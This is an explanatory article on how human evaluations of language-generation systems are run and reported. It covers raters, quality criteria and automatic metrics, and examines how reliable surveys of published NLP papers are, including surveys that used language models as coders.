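# How human evaluations are conducted in natural language processing: what surveys of published papers show

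## What is a human evaluation of a language system?

A human evaluation is an experiment in which people assess what one or more language systems have produced. Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems to handle human language. Natural language generation (NLG) is the part of NLP that deals with systems that write, for example by summarising articles, answering questions or replying in a conversation. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, recalls that in 1990 NLG researchers mostly defended a system with linguistic or engineering arguments and gave no numbers, whereas today the field expects a structured experiment. Human evaluation is the most highly regarded kind, and Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, describe it as still the gold standard for long generated texts, on which automatic scores work poorly.

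Most of what we know about how researchers run human evaluations comes from surveys, which are systematic reviews of published papers. Readers need to know the parts of an evaluation to understand a survey's figures, so this section describes a small invented example.

### An evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a research group has built a system, D, that summarizes a news article in three sentences. The group wants to know whether D writes better summaries than two published systems, B and C, and a crude one, A, that only copies the article's first three sentences. (A system is anything that turns an input into text, so A counts as one.) The group picks 40 news articles at random, runs all four systems on each, and gets 160 summaries.

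It then finds three graduate students to act as raters, the people who give judgements in a human evaluation. Papers also call them participants, annotators, evaluators or judges. Each rater sees one article on screen with one summary beneath it, without any hint of which system wrote the summary. An item is whatever a rater assesses at one time. Here it is a single summary, but in another experiment it might be a set of summaries to compare.

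Three questions appear below the summary, each with a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Fluency is whether the individual sentences are grammatical and easy to read, coherence is whether they build on one another, and informativeness is whether the summary includes the important content of the article. Each aspect of quality that the rater judges is called a quality criterion. A rater could score fluency without seeing the article, but would need the article to score informativeness.

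A judgement is one response by one rater to one item on one quality criterion. Each student reads all 160 summaries and answers three questions about each, which makes 480 judgements per student and 1,440 in all. On D's summary of a story about a closed bridge, the students give 5, 4 and 4 for fluency but 2, 4 and 3 for informativeness, because one of them thinks the reopening date, which D left out, was the whole point of the story. The students don't try to resolve the disagreement. For D's fluency score in their table, they add up the scores from all three raters on its 40 summaries and divide the total, 504, by 120 to get 4.2.

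| System | Fluency | Coherence | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (copies the first three sentences) | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| B | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| C | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| D (new) | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

A unsurprisingly scores highest on fluency, since journalists wrote its sentences. D scores higher than C on informativeness and, less clearly, on coherence. The group cannot tell from the table alone whether those gaps would hold with different articles or raters.

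The mean of 4.2 also does not show how D's 120 scores are distributed. They might be 96 fours and 24 fives, which would make D consistently decent, or 96 fives and 24 ones, which would mean that one judgement in five found a serious failure. For some uses that difference matters more than the mean. Reiter points out that a medical system which gives harmful output in 0.1% of cases is unacceptable, and a failure that rare would hardly change an average.

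Real evaluations have the same parts, sometimes in much larger numbers. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 16 summarisation systems on 100 news articles. Eight people scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Five were crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform (here Amazon Mechanical Turk), and three were experts who had written about summarisation. This produced 12,800 annotations of four scores each, or 51,200 judgements. The study included a system that copies, like system A. The experts gave it a mean of 4.94 for fluency, the highest of any system, and 4.16 for coherence, within 0.02 of the best.

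The four criteria in *SummEval* were fluency, coherence, relevance (the selection of important content) and consistency (whether the summary's facts match the article). A list like this works only if raters can tell the criteria apart. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, tried the same four and found that inter-rater agreement, the extent to which raters give the same response to the same item, was close to zero. The study kept only coherence and consistency.

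### Three distinctions

The invented group could have measured the same qualities in other ways. In *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020) separate what an evaluation assesses (the quality criterion) from how it assesses it. They describe the "how" partly through three pairs of terms: intrinsic or extrinsic, absolute or relative, and subjective or objective. In principle, any criterion can go with any combination of these.

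In an intrinsic evaluation, people judge the text itself, while an extrinsic evaluation measures whether the text helps someone do a task. To make the example extrinsic, the group would give people only the summary and test how well they could answer questions about the news. Pu, Gao and Wan did this in *Is Summary Useful or Not?* (2023), and also had people assign topic tags to articles and judge how similar two articles were. A web page recorded their answers and the time they took. Some participants worked from the full article and others from a summary. Nobody saw two versions of the same article, because someone who had read the full story could answer from memory. The summaries helped most with tagging and similarity, where an overall impression is enough, and less with answering questions. A single score for informativeness would not show that a summary can be useful for one task and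 poor for another.

*Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) gives older examples of extrinsic evaluation. One researcher counted the mistakes people made while following computer-written instructions. Another team sent smokers personalised letters and reported how many recipients gave up smoking. Celikyilmaz and colleagues consider extrinsic evaluation the most meaningful kind, but also expensive and hard to run. According to *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019), the system must also be tested in its intended setting or a fair simulation of it, and many research systems handle only part of a larger task and have no such setting.

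A simulation should represent real use fairly. Reiter cites a 2026 study of health advice in which language models did well when they received a patient's scenario directly and when another model played the patient. They did much worse with real people, whose questions were often confused.

Judgements can also be absolute or relative. In the example, the students gave absolute judgements, scoring one summary at a time. If the group had shown them all four summaries of an article side by side and asked them to rank the summaries by preference, the judgements would have been relative. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) describes a project that used both methods on summaries from the same systems. In one study, annotators scored coherence on a seven-point scale, and in another they ranked the summaries of each document from best to worst.

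Celikyilmaz and colleagues note that raters sometimes agree more when they compare outputs than when they score them. A ranking doesn't show whether the top-ranked output is any good, because the best of four bad summaries still comes first. Comparing outputs in pairs is also laborious, since four systems make six pairs per article and the sixteen in *SummEval* would make 120. Best-worst scaling reduces the work by having the rater pick only the best and the worst of a set.

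The distinction between absolute and relative evaluation is not always clear. In *SummEval*, raters gave each summary its own scores, as in an absolute evaluation, but they saw summaries of the same article in groups and could hardly avoid comparing them. Each group included a human-written summary as a common point of reference.

All 1,440 judgements in the invented example are subjective because each records somebody's opinion. An objective measure records something that can be counted or timed, such as mouse clicks or seconds. Belz and colleagues use readability to illustrate the difference. One experimenter times people as they read, assuming that they read more readable texts faster, while another asks them to rate readability out of five. Both might report a result for "readability", but they might not rank the same systems highest.

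"Objective" and "extrinsic" mean different things, although extrinsic evaluations often use objective measures such as time taken or the number of right answers. If people use a manual and then rate how useful it was, Belz and colleagues class the measure as subjective and intrinsic, because the experimenter has collected opinions about the manual and has not measured whether anyone managed the task. An experimenter could also assess a chatbot's friendliness objectively by counting certain words in its replies, but the count would not measure the chatbot's effect on anyone.

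### Automatic metrics, and why people remain the reference

Human evaluation is slow. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, put the cost of even a simple manual evaluation, on the scale of a large summarisation contest of the time, at more than 3,000 hours of work. Researchers therefore also use automatic metrics, programs that compute a score without asking anyone. The two best known are BLEU, which came from machine translation, and ROUGE, which Lin designed for summaries. Both compare the system's text with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input, and both count shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. With a single reference, the basic version of ROUGE is

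ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that also occur in the system's text) ÷ (all n-grams in the reference).

This measures recall, which is how much of the reference the system reproduced. BLEU is based on precision, so it divides by the number of n-grams in the system's own text. It then combines the results for several values of *n* and penalises texts that are too short.

Lin's own example shows the weakness of such counting. The reference is "police killed the gunman", which contains three two-word runs. The system outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each match one of them, "the gunman", so both score one third, even though the second reverses who killed whom. Lin introduced variants of ROUGE that take more account of word order and do separate the two sentences, but they still measure resemblance to a reference, which is a doubtful stand-in for quality.

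A document has many good summaries, and a handful of references cannot cover them. A system may therefore lose points for a correct sentence that nobody anticipated, as van der Lee and colleagues observe. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, add that comparison with references becomes less reliable as the task becomes more open-ended, and that the references themselves have flaws. In *SummEval*, the experts also scored the human-written reference summaries and gave them a mean of 3.26 for coherence, while the best system got 4.18. Many of these references were bullet points run together, and some contained advertisements for other articles. A system that imitated them perfectly would have written worse summaries. Reiter concludes that when a current system's output may be better than what a person would write, it makes no sense to score it by its similarity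 to a person's text.

People are going to read the text, so its quality depends on how readers judge it. Metrics are cheap, quick and repeatable, and van der Lee and colleagues would not ask for a human evaluation at every step of development. But a metric is trustworthy only if its scores agree with human judgements.

Researchers test this through meta-evaluation, comparing a metric's scores with human judgements of the same outputs. Suppose a metric ranks the four invented systems C, D, A, B, while the students' means for informativeness rank them D, C, B, A. Of the six possible pairs of systems, the two rankings agree on four and disagree on two, so Kendall's tau, a common measure of rank correlation, is (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or about 0.33. A tau of 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. When Fabbri and colleagues compared metrics with their experts' judgements, the version of ROUGE that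 counts single words had a tau of 0.25 for coherence and 0.53 for consistency. Researchers now run the same kind of test on large language models that act as judges.

All this makes human judgement the reference, but it does not show that any particular set of human judgements is good enough to serve as one. Belz and colleagues complain that when a metric and a human evaluation disagree, researchers doubt the metric, even if the human evaluation was poor or the two were meant to assess different things. Their complaint is reasonable. Lin's paper treats the human scores as ground truth, so if those scores are careless, a metric that matches them will reproduce their errors.

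### Two papers, one score

If a second group also reports a fluency of 4.2 for its own summariser, that system may still not be as fluent as D. The second group may have used easier articles or asked different people. It may also have meant something else by "fluency". Of the evaluations of fluency that Belz and colleagues compare, one asked only about grammar and another also asked about logic.

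The choice of raters alone can change a score by more than the gap between a good system and a mediocre one. In *SummEval*, a summary about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover got 5.0 for fluency from experts and 3.4 from crowd workers, though both groups had the same instructions and scale. When Fabbri and colleagues averaged each summary's scores within the two groups, they found almost no correlation between experts and crowd workers.

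In the first group's table, the 4.2 for C and the 4.2 for D are comparable because the same three students read both systems' summaries of the same 40 articles and answered the same question about them. The raters, articles and question may all differ between the two papers. A reader who wants to compare scores across the papers has to look up who the raters were, what they read and what they were asked, which is possible only if both papers include these details.

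## How do surveys of published papers collect their figures, and how reliable are they?

To learn how a whole field runs its human evaluations, researchers gather details from hundreds of papers and count the results. The people or language models that record each paper's properties are called coders. Such a survey resembles a human evaluation, with papers as the items and coders as the raters. Coders can misread a paper or disagree about it, and a sample of papers can be as unrepresentative as a sample of texts.

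### The procedure

*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) documents each step of its survey. The survey began with all 578 papers published from 2000 to 2019 at the International Natural Language Generation Conference (INLG) and at ENLG, the European workshop that merged with it in 2016. Using only these specialist meetings made the selection rule simple, but it excluded the large share of NLG research that appears elsewhere, notably at ACL and EMNLP, the two biggest NLP conferences.

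The team then filtered the papers by skimming section headings and searching each file for "human", "subject" and "eval", which left 217. They read these more closely and kept the 165 that fitted their definition of a human evaluation, in which people assess outputs against some criterion or an experimenter measures how people use the outputs.

The coding scheme had 16 attributes. Four described the system, four the quality criterion, and eight how the experimenters collected responses, such as the type and size of the rating scale. Coders chose from a fixed list for seven attributes and wrote free text for the other nine. Nine of the authors did the coding. In the first round they had no formal guidelines, and when a second person checked each paper, the two often differed considerably. They then wrote guidelines, tested their agreement and revised the scheme. After recoding 80 papers in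 pairs, they tested and revised again before coding all 165 papers. Each paper still took 25 to 30 minutes in that last round, so a single pass through all of them took about 75 hours.

A survey's figures also depend on what it counts. For most attributes, Howcroft and colleagues counted evaluations, treating the rating of one quality criterion as one evaluation, which gave 478 evaluations in the 165 papers. They concede that this inflates some figures, since a paper that rates four criteria on the same scale adds four to the count for that scale. Counting papers or experiments has problems too, because a single paper may contain several experiments with different designs, and it is not always clear where one experiment ends and the next begins.

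### The main surveys

The earliest general survey, *A Snapshot of NLG Evaluation Practices 2005 - 2014* (Gkatzia and Mahamood, 2015), is much smaller. It gathered 79 papers on complete NLG systems rather than single components, and sorted their evaluations into four broad types. Van der Lee and colleagues read 89 papers from 2018, 51 from INLG and 38 from four ACL tracks (machine translation, summarisation, question answering and generation). They noticed no real difference between the two venues and merged the two sets. An extended journal version, *Human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2021), links its advice to the stages of a research project, from planning to release.

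Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, were looking for experiments to repeat, and their figures on current practice are a by-product of that search. They searched the ACL Anthology, an online archive of NLP papers, for papers from ACL and the journal TACL that contained both "human evaluation" and "participants". After discarding unsuitable papers, they emailed the researchers behind the remaining 116 to ask for missing details, and ended with 28 experiments from 20 papers. Bojic, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework*, reviewed 173 papers as groundwork for their own evaluation method. They found these papers by searching Google Scholar for "human evaluation" at five conferences.

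Two surveys from 2026 are far larger because the researchers used language models for part of the reading. Mei and colleagues started from 9,172 conference papers, used keywords and then three language models to find those that used people to evaluate long generated texts, and coded 284 by hand. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues gave 14,171 papers to three language models and analysed 3,334. Mei and colleagues answered 37 questions about each paper's human evaluation, while Yang and colleagues mainly recorded whether a paper had one and which criteria it used, along with its automatic metrics and any use of language models as judges.

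| Survey | Venues and years | Papers at each stage | Coders | Check on the coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gkatzia and Mahamood | ENLG, INLG, five general conferences, some journals; 2005–2014 | 79 | Two people | Kappa 0.824 on 22 papers |
| van der Lee and colleagues | INLG and four ACL tracks; 2018 | 89 | People | No agreement figure |
| Howcroft and colleagues | INLG and ENLG; 2000–2019 | 578 → 217 → 165 | Nine people | Two tests on ten papers each |
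| Belz and colleagues (2023) | ACL and TACL; 2018–2022 | 177 → 116 → 20 | Three people for the 28 experiments | Second person checked each experiment |
| Bojic and colleagues | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, EACL, COLING; 2019–2023 | 203 → 186 → 173 | Three people | Pilot on three papers, then discussion |
| Mei and colleagues | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, EACL, AACL; 2023–2025 | 9,172 → 8,408 → 3,620 → 1,891 → 356 → 284 | Five people for the 284 | 81% on yes/no questions, five papers |
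| Yang and colleagues | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, INLG; 2020–2025 | 14,171 → 8,665 → 3,334 | Four language models | People coded 110 papers |

### How far human coders agree

Gkatzia and Mahamood's two coders agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.824 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But they only had to decide whether an evaluation used, for example, an automatic metric or users' opinions, which is clear in most papers.

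Howcroft and colleagues' coders had a harder task. Different papers can use the same word for different qualities, so the coders had to work out from all the information in a paper which quality the raters had judged, and then choose a standardised name for it. They agreed poorly on these names. In the second test, Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 at chance level, was 0.12 for the nine coders working alone and 0.19 for four pairs who had first settled their differences. It was 0.25 for five individuals selected afterwards because their answers agreed most with everyone else's. Agreement was higher on other attributes. For the same three groups, alpha was 0.39, 0.51 and 0.64 for the type of rating instrument, and 0.50, 0.53 and 0.71 for the system's task. The team improved the guidelines again after that test but did not run another, so the agreement behind the final figures may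 be somewhat higher.

Howcroft and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the papers, many of which never define the criterion or quote the question that raters answered, so coders have to guess. Some coders also matched a single criterion to several standard names, which makes exact agreement less likely. These explanations are plausible, but a count that depends on guesses is still uncertain. The count of 204 different names for criteria is fairly reliable because the names appear in the papers. Reducing those names to 71 distinct criteria depends on the attribute with the weakest agreement, and another team could easily arrive at 50 or 100.

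Mei and colleagues mostly avoided such interpretation. Their coders gave a paper credit for including any information on a point, without judging whether it was enough, so the published percentages probably understate the gaps in reporting. Where a paper had several human evaluations, they coded only the first.

Before coding, the two lead authors trained three contributors for three weeks and then compared each contributor's answers with their own agreed answers on five papers. On yes/no questions, average agreement was 81% and kappa was 0.51, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 61%. On questions with several possible answers, agreement was 69% where coders chose one and 53% where they could choose more. The paper also gives a different figure for yes/no questions, 73%, in a passage that Mei and colleagues offer as a template for good reporting. Five papers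 were too few to show which of the 37 questions caused the disagreement, so the team reports agreement only for the questions as a whole. One of the lead authors later rechecked 105 papers that others had coded.

Errors of this size matter most for rare practices. Suppose 10% of papers follow a practice and coders misclassify one paper in ten at random. In every 100 papers, they will miss 1 of the 10 that follow it and wrongly count 9 of the 90 that don't, so the survey will report 18%. Real errors are unlikely to be this evenly spread, because coders can overlook a detail buried in an appendix more easily than they can invent one, but small percentages are still less reliable than they look.

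### Language models as coders

Mei and colleagues first filtered papers by keywords such as "dialogue" and "summarization", but this kept 92% of them, so the selection depended mostly on three language models. Each model classified papers by whether they dealt with long-form generation and whether people evaluated the output. A paper was kept if at least two models labeled it as meeting both conditions. People then read 356 of the selected papers and found that 72 failed one or both conditions, a false-positive rate of 20%. If that rate holds throughout, nearly 400 of the 1,891 selected papers should have been excluded.

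Errors in the other direction seem rarer. The team read 50 long-form papers that the models had rejected for having no human evaluation and found that 3 (6%) did have one. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

Mei and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the best of three models in a small trial, to code the papers that nobody had coded by hand. They compared its answers with people's on 125 papers. Its accuracy ranged from 34% on the form of the rating task to 100% on whether a paper used a power analysis to choose its sample size. They report model-coded results only for questions with accuracy above 75%, but this excludes little when nearly all the answers are "no". None of the hand-coded papers used a power analysis, so a program that always answered "no" would also have scored 100%. Hand coders found ethics review in 11% of papers and data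 filtering in 6%, so always answering "no" would be right about 89% and 94% of the time. The model was right 88% and 90% of the time, yet both questions passed the threshold. Mei and colleagues treat the hand-coded results as their main findings, and those are the safer results to rely on.

Yang and colleagues checked their models more thoroughly. Eleven researchers coded 110 papers that the models had classed as NLG, with two people coding each paper and a third settling disagreements. The models' combined answer on whether a paper includes a human evaluation matched the people's in 90% of cases, about as often as the two people had matched each other (92%). The models identified every paper that the people had marked "yes" (a recall of 1.0), but only three quarters of the papers the models marked "yes" had a human evaluation (a precision of 0.75). Those figures are consistent with the models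 marking 44 papers "yes" (40% of the sample) and the people marking 33 (30%).

The bias in the final results is probably smaller than that. Most of the mistakes were in papers that people did not class as NLG, and where people and models agreed that a paper was NLG, they also agreed about human evaluation 96% of the time. Yang and colleagues later dropped 15 kinds of task, including code generation and mathematical reasoning, which removed many of the doubtful papers. They also had two readers check 120 papers that the models had rejected as not NLG, and both agreed with the rejection for 117.

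The choice of model still affects the result. One model labelled 34.4% of the 14,171 papers as containing human evaluation, while the other two labelled about 27%. After a vote among the three and a check by a fourth model, the figure was 26.5%. Using only the model with the highest figure would have counted about 1,100 more papers than this final result.

Models are weaker at extracting details. In a separate exercise on 90 papers, Yang and colleagues compared how many results people and a model could extract on how well automated judges agree with human ones. People found an average of 13.9 per paper and the model 4.3. The researchers attribute the gap to the software that converted the papers to plain text, which lost most of the tables. Any survey that relies on similar conversion may miss numbers that appear only in tables, where many papers report their human evaluations.

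Yang and colleagues used a model to sort 7,418 differently worded quality criteria into an existing classification. Two people inspected 155 of its choices and gave them average marks of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5. These marks cannot be compared directly with Howcroft and colleagues' 0.12 to 0.25 because the tasks were different. Howcroft's coders had to decide independently what each paper had measured, whereas Yang's model was given only the criterion's name, and the two people judged whether its answer was acceptable. If a paper uses "fluency" to mean grammar, the model's answer can get full marks and still be wrong about what the experiment measured.

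### How the sample moves the figures

Four of the surveys recorded whether a paper states how many raters it used. The share of papers that did was 55% in the survey by van der Lee and colleagues, 49% in Belz and colleagues, 83% in Bojic and colleagues, and 77% in Mei and colleagues. Publication date does not explain the 34-point gap between Bojic and Belz, because the papers they surveyed come from largely the same years (2019 to 2023 for Bojic and 2018 to 2022 for Belz).

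The surveys' figures may differ because of how each survey defines the number of evaluators. Belz and colleagues wanted the total number of different people who took part in an experiment. Many papers that use crowd workers say that three people judged each item but not how many took part in total, and a more lenient coder might accept three as the number of evaluators.

The search can also skew the sample. Belz and colleagues required the word "participants", so their sample leaves out any paper that only calls its raters annotators or judges. Bojic and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers from five conferences over more than four years and found 203. Mei and colleagues found 192 at ACL 2023 alone, even though they looked only for long-form generation. Even allowing for false positives, Google Scholar must have returned a small fraction of the papers that existed, and there is no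 way to know whether those papers were typical.

Belz and colleagues also removed studies that ran over a long period, needed highly specialised raters such as doctors, or would have cost more than an estimated $2,000 in payments to raters. This was sensible for a team planning to repeat the experiments, but it means the remaining 116 papers underrepresent large evaluations and those by experts. The number of judgements in each paper is often a rough estimate, because few papers explain clearly how systems, items and raters were combined.

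The sample then shrank through correspondence with authors, who replied about 45 of the 116 papers and supplied enough information to continue for only 20. Most often, those who replied but couldn't help had done the work in a university post they had since left, usually as graduate students, and had not kept the files. The 28 remaining experiments come from people who answer emails and keep records, and who may well run more careful experiments than average. The numbers of raters may already reflect this. Of the 57 papers that stated a number, 11 had more than 20 raters, compared with 8 of the 23 experiments for which the authors helped to establish the number. With groups this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

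Mei and colleagues provide the most recent detailed figures, but the 356 papers they sampled for hand-coding date only from 2024 and 2025, and 256 of them are from 2024. They planned to sample about a fifth of the eligible papers from each conference. However, they first assigned papers without mixing the conferences, then cut the total because the work proved so difficult, so ACL 2024 supplied 135 papers and ACL 2025 only 70. EMNLP 2025, the largest conference in their corpus, took place after they had finished. Even if the 284 papers were a perfectly random sample, a share near 50% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The paper's appendix lists standard errors of around 0.001, which would imply a far smaller margin, but these appear to measure the precision of the averages over 500 simulated resamplings, not the uncertainty from having only 284 papers.

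The surveys are not independent of one another. Both 2026 corpora include ACL and EMNLP papers from 2023 to 2025, so where their figures agree, they are partly describing the same papers.

### A percentage of what?

Gkatzia and Mahamood found that 42 of their 79 papers used automatic metrics and 50 asked people for their opinions of the text. Thirteen measured whether users succeeded at a task, and five measured whether the system achieved its purpose. These counts add up to 110 because some papers used more than one method. The survey calculates its percentages from that total, which gives 38.2% for automatic metrics and 45.4% for opinions. As shares of the 79 papers, they would be 53% and 63%.

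Later surveys quoted the smaller figures as if they were shares of papers. Van der Lee and colleagues compared the 38.2% with their own finding that 80% of papers in 2018 used automatic metrics. The share probably did rise, but from 53% rather than 38.2%. Howcroft and colleagues compared the 45.4% with the 28.5% of their own papers that had a human evaluation. That comparison is also flawed because Gkatzia and Mahamood included only papers about complete systems, whereas Howcroft and colleagues divided by every paper at the conference, including those with no system to evaluate.

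The base for percentages can also change within one survey. Van der Lee and colleagues report that three of all 89 papers (3%) had an extrinsic evaluation. A few paragraphs later, they report that 14 papers (28%) used a handful of expert raters, which implies a base of 50, presumably the papers that had a human evaluation. On that base, the share with an extrinsic evaluation would be 6%.

Papers that omit information cause a similar difficulty. Belz and colleagues report that 60% of papers used crowd workers, but this counts only papers that identified their raters. The share of all 116 papers is 41%, and the true figure depends on who the raters were in the 37 papers that did not identify them. The survey's headline result, that just 13% of papers were both practical to repeat and sufficiently documented, matches 15 out of 116, but those 116 had already been judged practical to repeat. As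 a share of the original 177 papers it would be 8%, although some of those only discussed human evaluation and should not be counted.

Two correct percentages can even move in opposite directions if they are shares of different sets of papers. According to counts from Mei and colleagues' filters, 21% of all ACL papers in 2023 and 22% in 2025 evaluated long-form generation with people. Among ACL papers on long-form generation, the share fell from 66% to 44%, because the number of such papers almost tripled.

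Changing the base of a percentage doesn't correct errors in what the papers report. When Belz and colleagues asked about the "expert annotators" in some papers, the authors replied that these annotators were graduate students or colleagues. A coder working only from the papers would have recorded them as experts.

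## Who does the judging?

Researchers recruit whoever is available, including people on online platforms, freelancers and colleagues. Some papers present graduate students as "expert annotators", and many do not describe their raters at all.

### Rater types in published papers

Crowd workers were the most common raters in the 116 papers from 2018 to 2022 that Belz and colleagues screened. They were used in 47 papers, and in most of those they were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The raters were the authors, their colleagues or students in 21 papers and someone else in 14. In 37 papers, it was unclear who the raters were. The numbers add up to 119 because a paper can use more than one kind of rater.

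The balance was different in the 28 experiments for which authors supplied details. Crowd workers took part in 13, students in 8, colleagues in 7 and other people in 4. Students and colleagues together were about as common as crowd workers, rather than half as common. Perhaps researchers usually name a platform they paid for, but often don't think to mention that they asked people in their own department. But 28 experiments are too few to settle the point, and they are an unusual sample because they come only from authors who answered emails.

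The best figures for current practice come from Mei and colleagues, who hand-coded papers from 2024 and 2025. Of these papers, 29% gave no information about the raters' backgrounds. Among the rest, 50% used people the researchers called domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used the paper's own authors.

| Survey | Raters | Share of papers that describe their raters | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
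| Belz and colleagues, 2018–2022 | Crowd workers | 60% | 41% |
| | Authors, colleagues or students | 27% | 18% |
| | Others | 18% | 12% |
| Mei and colleagues, 2024–2025 | Domain experts, as the researchers call them | 50% | 35% |
| | Students | 31% | 22% |
| | Authors | 13% | 9% |

The two surveys in the table used different categories, so the table doesn't show that experts and students have replaced crowd workers. Mei and colleagues recorded the recruitment platform, which 65% of papers left out, rather than counting crowd workers. Belz and colleagues grouped students with authors and colleagues and did not count experts. Their sample had also left out specialists such as doctors. The texts differ too, since Mei's survey covers only long generated texts, which may call for more knowledgeable raters, while Belz's includes machine translation.

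Crowd work may still have declined. In 2022, Gehrmann and colleagues reported that some researchers were leaving crowdsourcing platforms because generated text had become so good that telling it from human writing took English teachers or raters they had trained in person. Neither survey can show how large that shift was.

Papers report little else about their raters. Mei and colleagues found education reported most often (48%), followed by language (27%), gender (12%) and country of residence (9%). Only 14% of papers gave any criteria for who could take part.

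Reporting seems to have improved since 2018. Van der Lee and colleagues found that 18% of papers from that year gave their raters' demographics, while Bojic and colleagues found that 71% of papers from 2019 to 2023 reported raters' backgrounds, the same share as in Mei's survey. But Bojic and colleagues counted papers that only named a crowdsourcing platform or set a minimum approval rate for workers, neither of which describes the raters themselves. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from lenient counting.

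Failing to report whether raters know the language is a particularly serious omission. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) reviewed 45 papers that used Mechanical Turk to evaluate English text such as stories, puns and metaphors. Only 11 mentioned testing workers' English or restricting the task to English-speaking countries. To see whether this mattered, the researchers had workers from other countries rate 200 stories by human writers. These workers gave the stories a mean coherence score of 3.45 out of 5, while workers from English-speaking countries with equally good records on the platform gave them mean scores between 3.92 and 4.11.

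Many researchers rely on raters' location to judge whether they speak the language, though location is only a rough guide and workers can disguise it with a virtual private network. Of the 28 experiments that Belz and colleagues examined, 10 used raters from a region where people speak the language, 2 required native speakers, and 12 required neither.

### What makes a rater an expert?

A domain expert in Mei's figures is anyone whom a paper's authors describe that way. Belz and colleagues followed the same rule, but they also recorded what the experts knew about. Raters had some expertise in 12 of the 28 experiments. In nine of these they were researchers, often "NLP experts", in two they were linguists, and in only one did they know the subject of the texts. (The earlier removal of papers with doctors lowers that last number.)

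A researcher who works on summarisation has probably thought about what coherence means and can apply a definition consistently. That helps with rating coherence, but not with checking whether a summary of a drug trial reports the side effects correctly. The three experts in *SummEval* had written about summarisation, while the experts in other experiments have been teachers or professional translators. A reader therefore has to know what a rater is an expert in before giving the scores more weight.

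The categories also overlap. The five coders for Mei and colleagues' survey were two doctoral students, two master's students and an undergraduate. All five had experience of reading and writing NLP papers and had co-written the survey. Under the survey's questions they would count as both students and authors, and a lenient coder could call them experts too. The language model that helped with the coding matched the human coders less often on whether raters were experts (74% of papers) than on whether they were students (84%) or authors (86%).

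### What each group offers

Crowd workers are quick to recruit, plentiful and unconnected with the laboratory. But platforms pay them by the task, which rewards speed. When Karpinska and colleagues examined the times at which workers submitted their ratings, they found one who took a median of 13 seconds to read a paragraph-length story and score it on four criteria. Mechanical Turk had recorded an average of 360 seconds for this worker, because its timer runs for every task a worker has open at once. The researchers removed everyone whose median time was below a low threshold of 40 seconds. This eliminated 42% of their ratings on average, and 72% in one experiment.

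These workers had already passed the usual filters. An approval rate above 90% is easy to reach because people who post tasks seldom reject work. By one estimate that Karpinska and colleagues cite, 95% of workers have a rate of 98% or more.

Better raters need not cost much more. Rating 200 stories cost Karpinska and colleagues $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 with English teachers they knew and $262.50 with certified teachers from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Finding suitable people may be the greater obstacle, since few NLP researchers know three English teachers they could hire. The team behind *RankGen* (2022), a system that ranks possible continuations of a text, later kept Mechanical Turk's interface but hired its raters on Upwork, citing the poor quality of Mechanical Turk workers' ratings. It advertised for people with experience writing, teaching or editing English.

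Students and colleagues are inexpensive judges. They can ask what an instruction means, and researchers can ask them about odd scores. However, they are more like one another than like the public. Van der Lee and colleagues compare this with psychology, where researchers drew general conclusions about people from samples that were mostly Western, educated and well off. Computer scientists may also accept chatbot answers that would confuse the chatbot's customers.

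Authors who judge their own system also want it to win. Hiding the systems' names offers limited protection, since someone who has spent months reading a system's output will often recognise it. Colleagues may also recognise the output and favour the system, though to a lesser degree. Judges with an interest in the result were once normal in machine translation. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports that entrants supplied the ratings in the early years of WMT, the field's annual competition. Those entrants wanted different systems to win, whereas a paper's authors all favour the same one.

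### The same texts, different raters

In *SummEval*, experts' and crowd workers' scores for the same summaries were almost uncorrelated. That alone does not show which group was right. Several experiments from 2021 made it possible to check by including texts by human writers or translators, which were nearly always better than machine output at the time.

Karpinska and colleagues took 200 stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to prompts, and had GPT-2, a language model from 2019, write stories for the same 200 prompts. They cut every story to at most 150 words. Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Separate groups of crowd workers rated the human stories on three different days, and another group rated GPT-2's. Three English teachers rated both sets, a week apart. The researchers did not tell any of the raters that a machine had written GPT-2's stories.

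| Mean score | Crowd, human stories (three days) | Crowd, GPT-2 | Teachers, human stories | Teachers, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.86–4.00 | 3.94 | 4.50 | 4.56 |
| Coherence | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 4.38 | 3.73 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 | 3.82 | 2.54 |
| Likability | 3.37–3.73 | 3.42 | 3.69 | 2.96 |

GPT-2's sentences were grammatical, but its stories soon drifted from the prompt. The teachers scored them 1.28 points lower than the human stories for relevance. The crowd workers scored them 0.27 points lower on two of the days and 0.02 points lower on the third. A researcher who ran the experiment only on that third day could have reported that GPT-2's stories were as relevant as the human ones.

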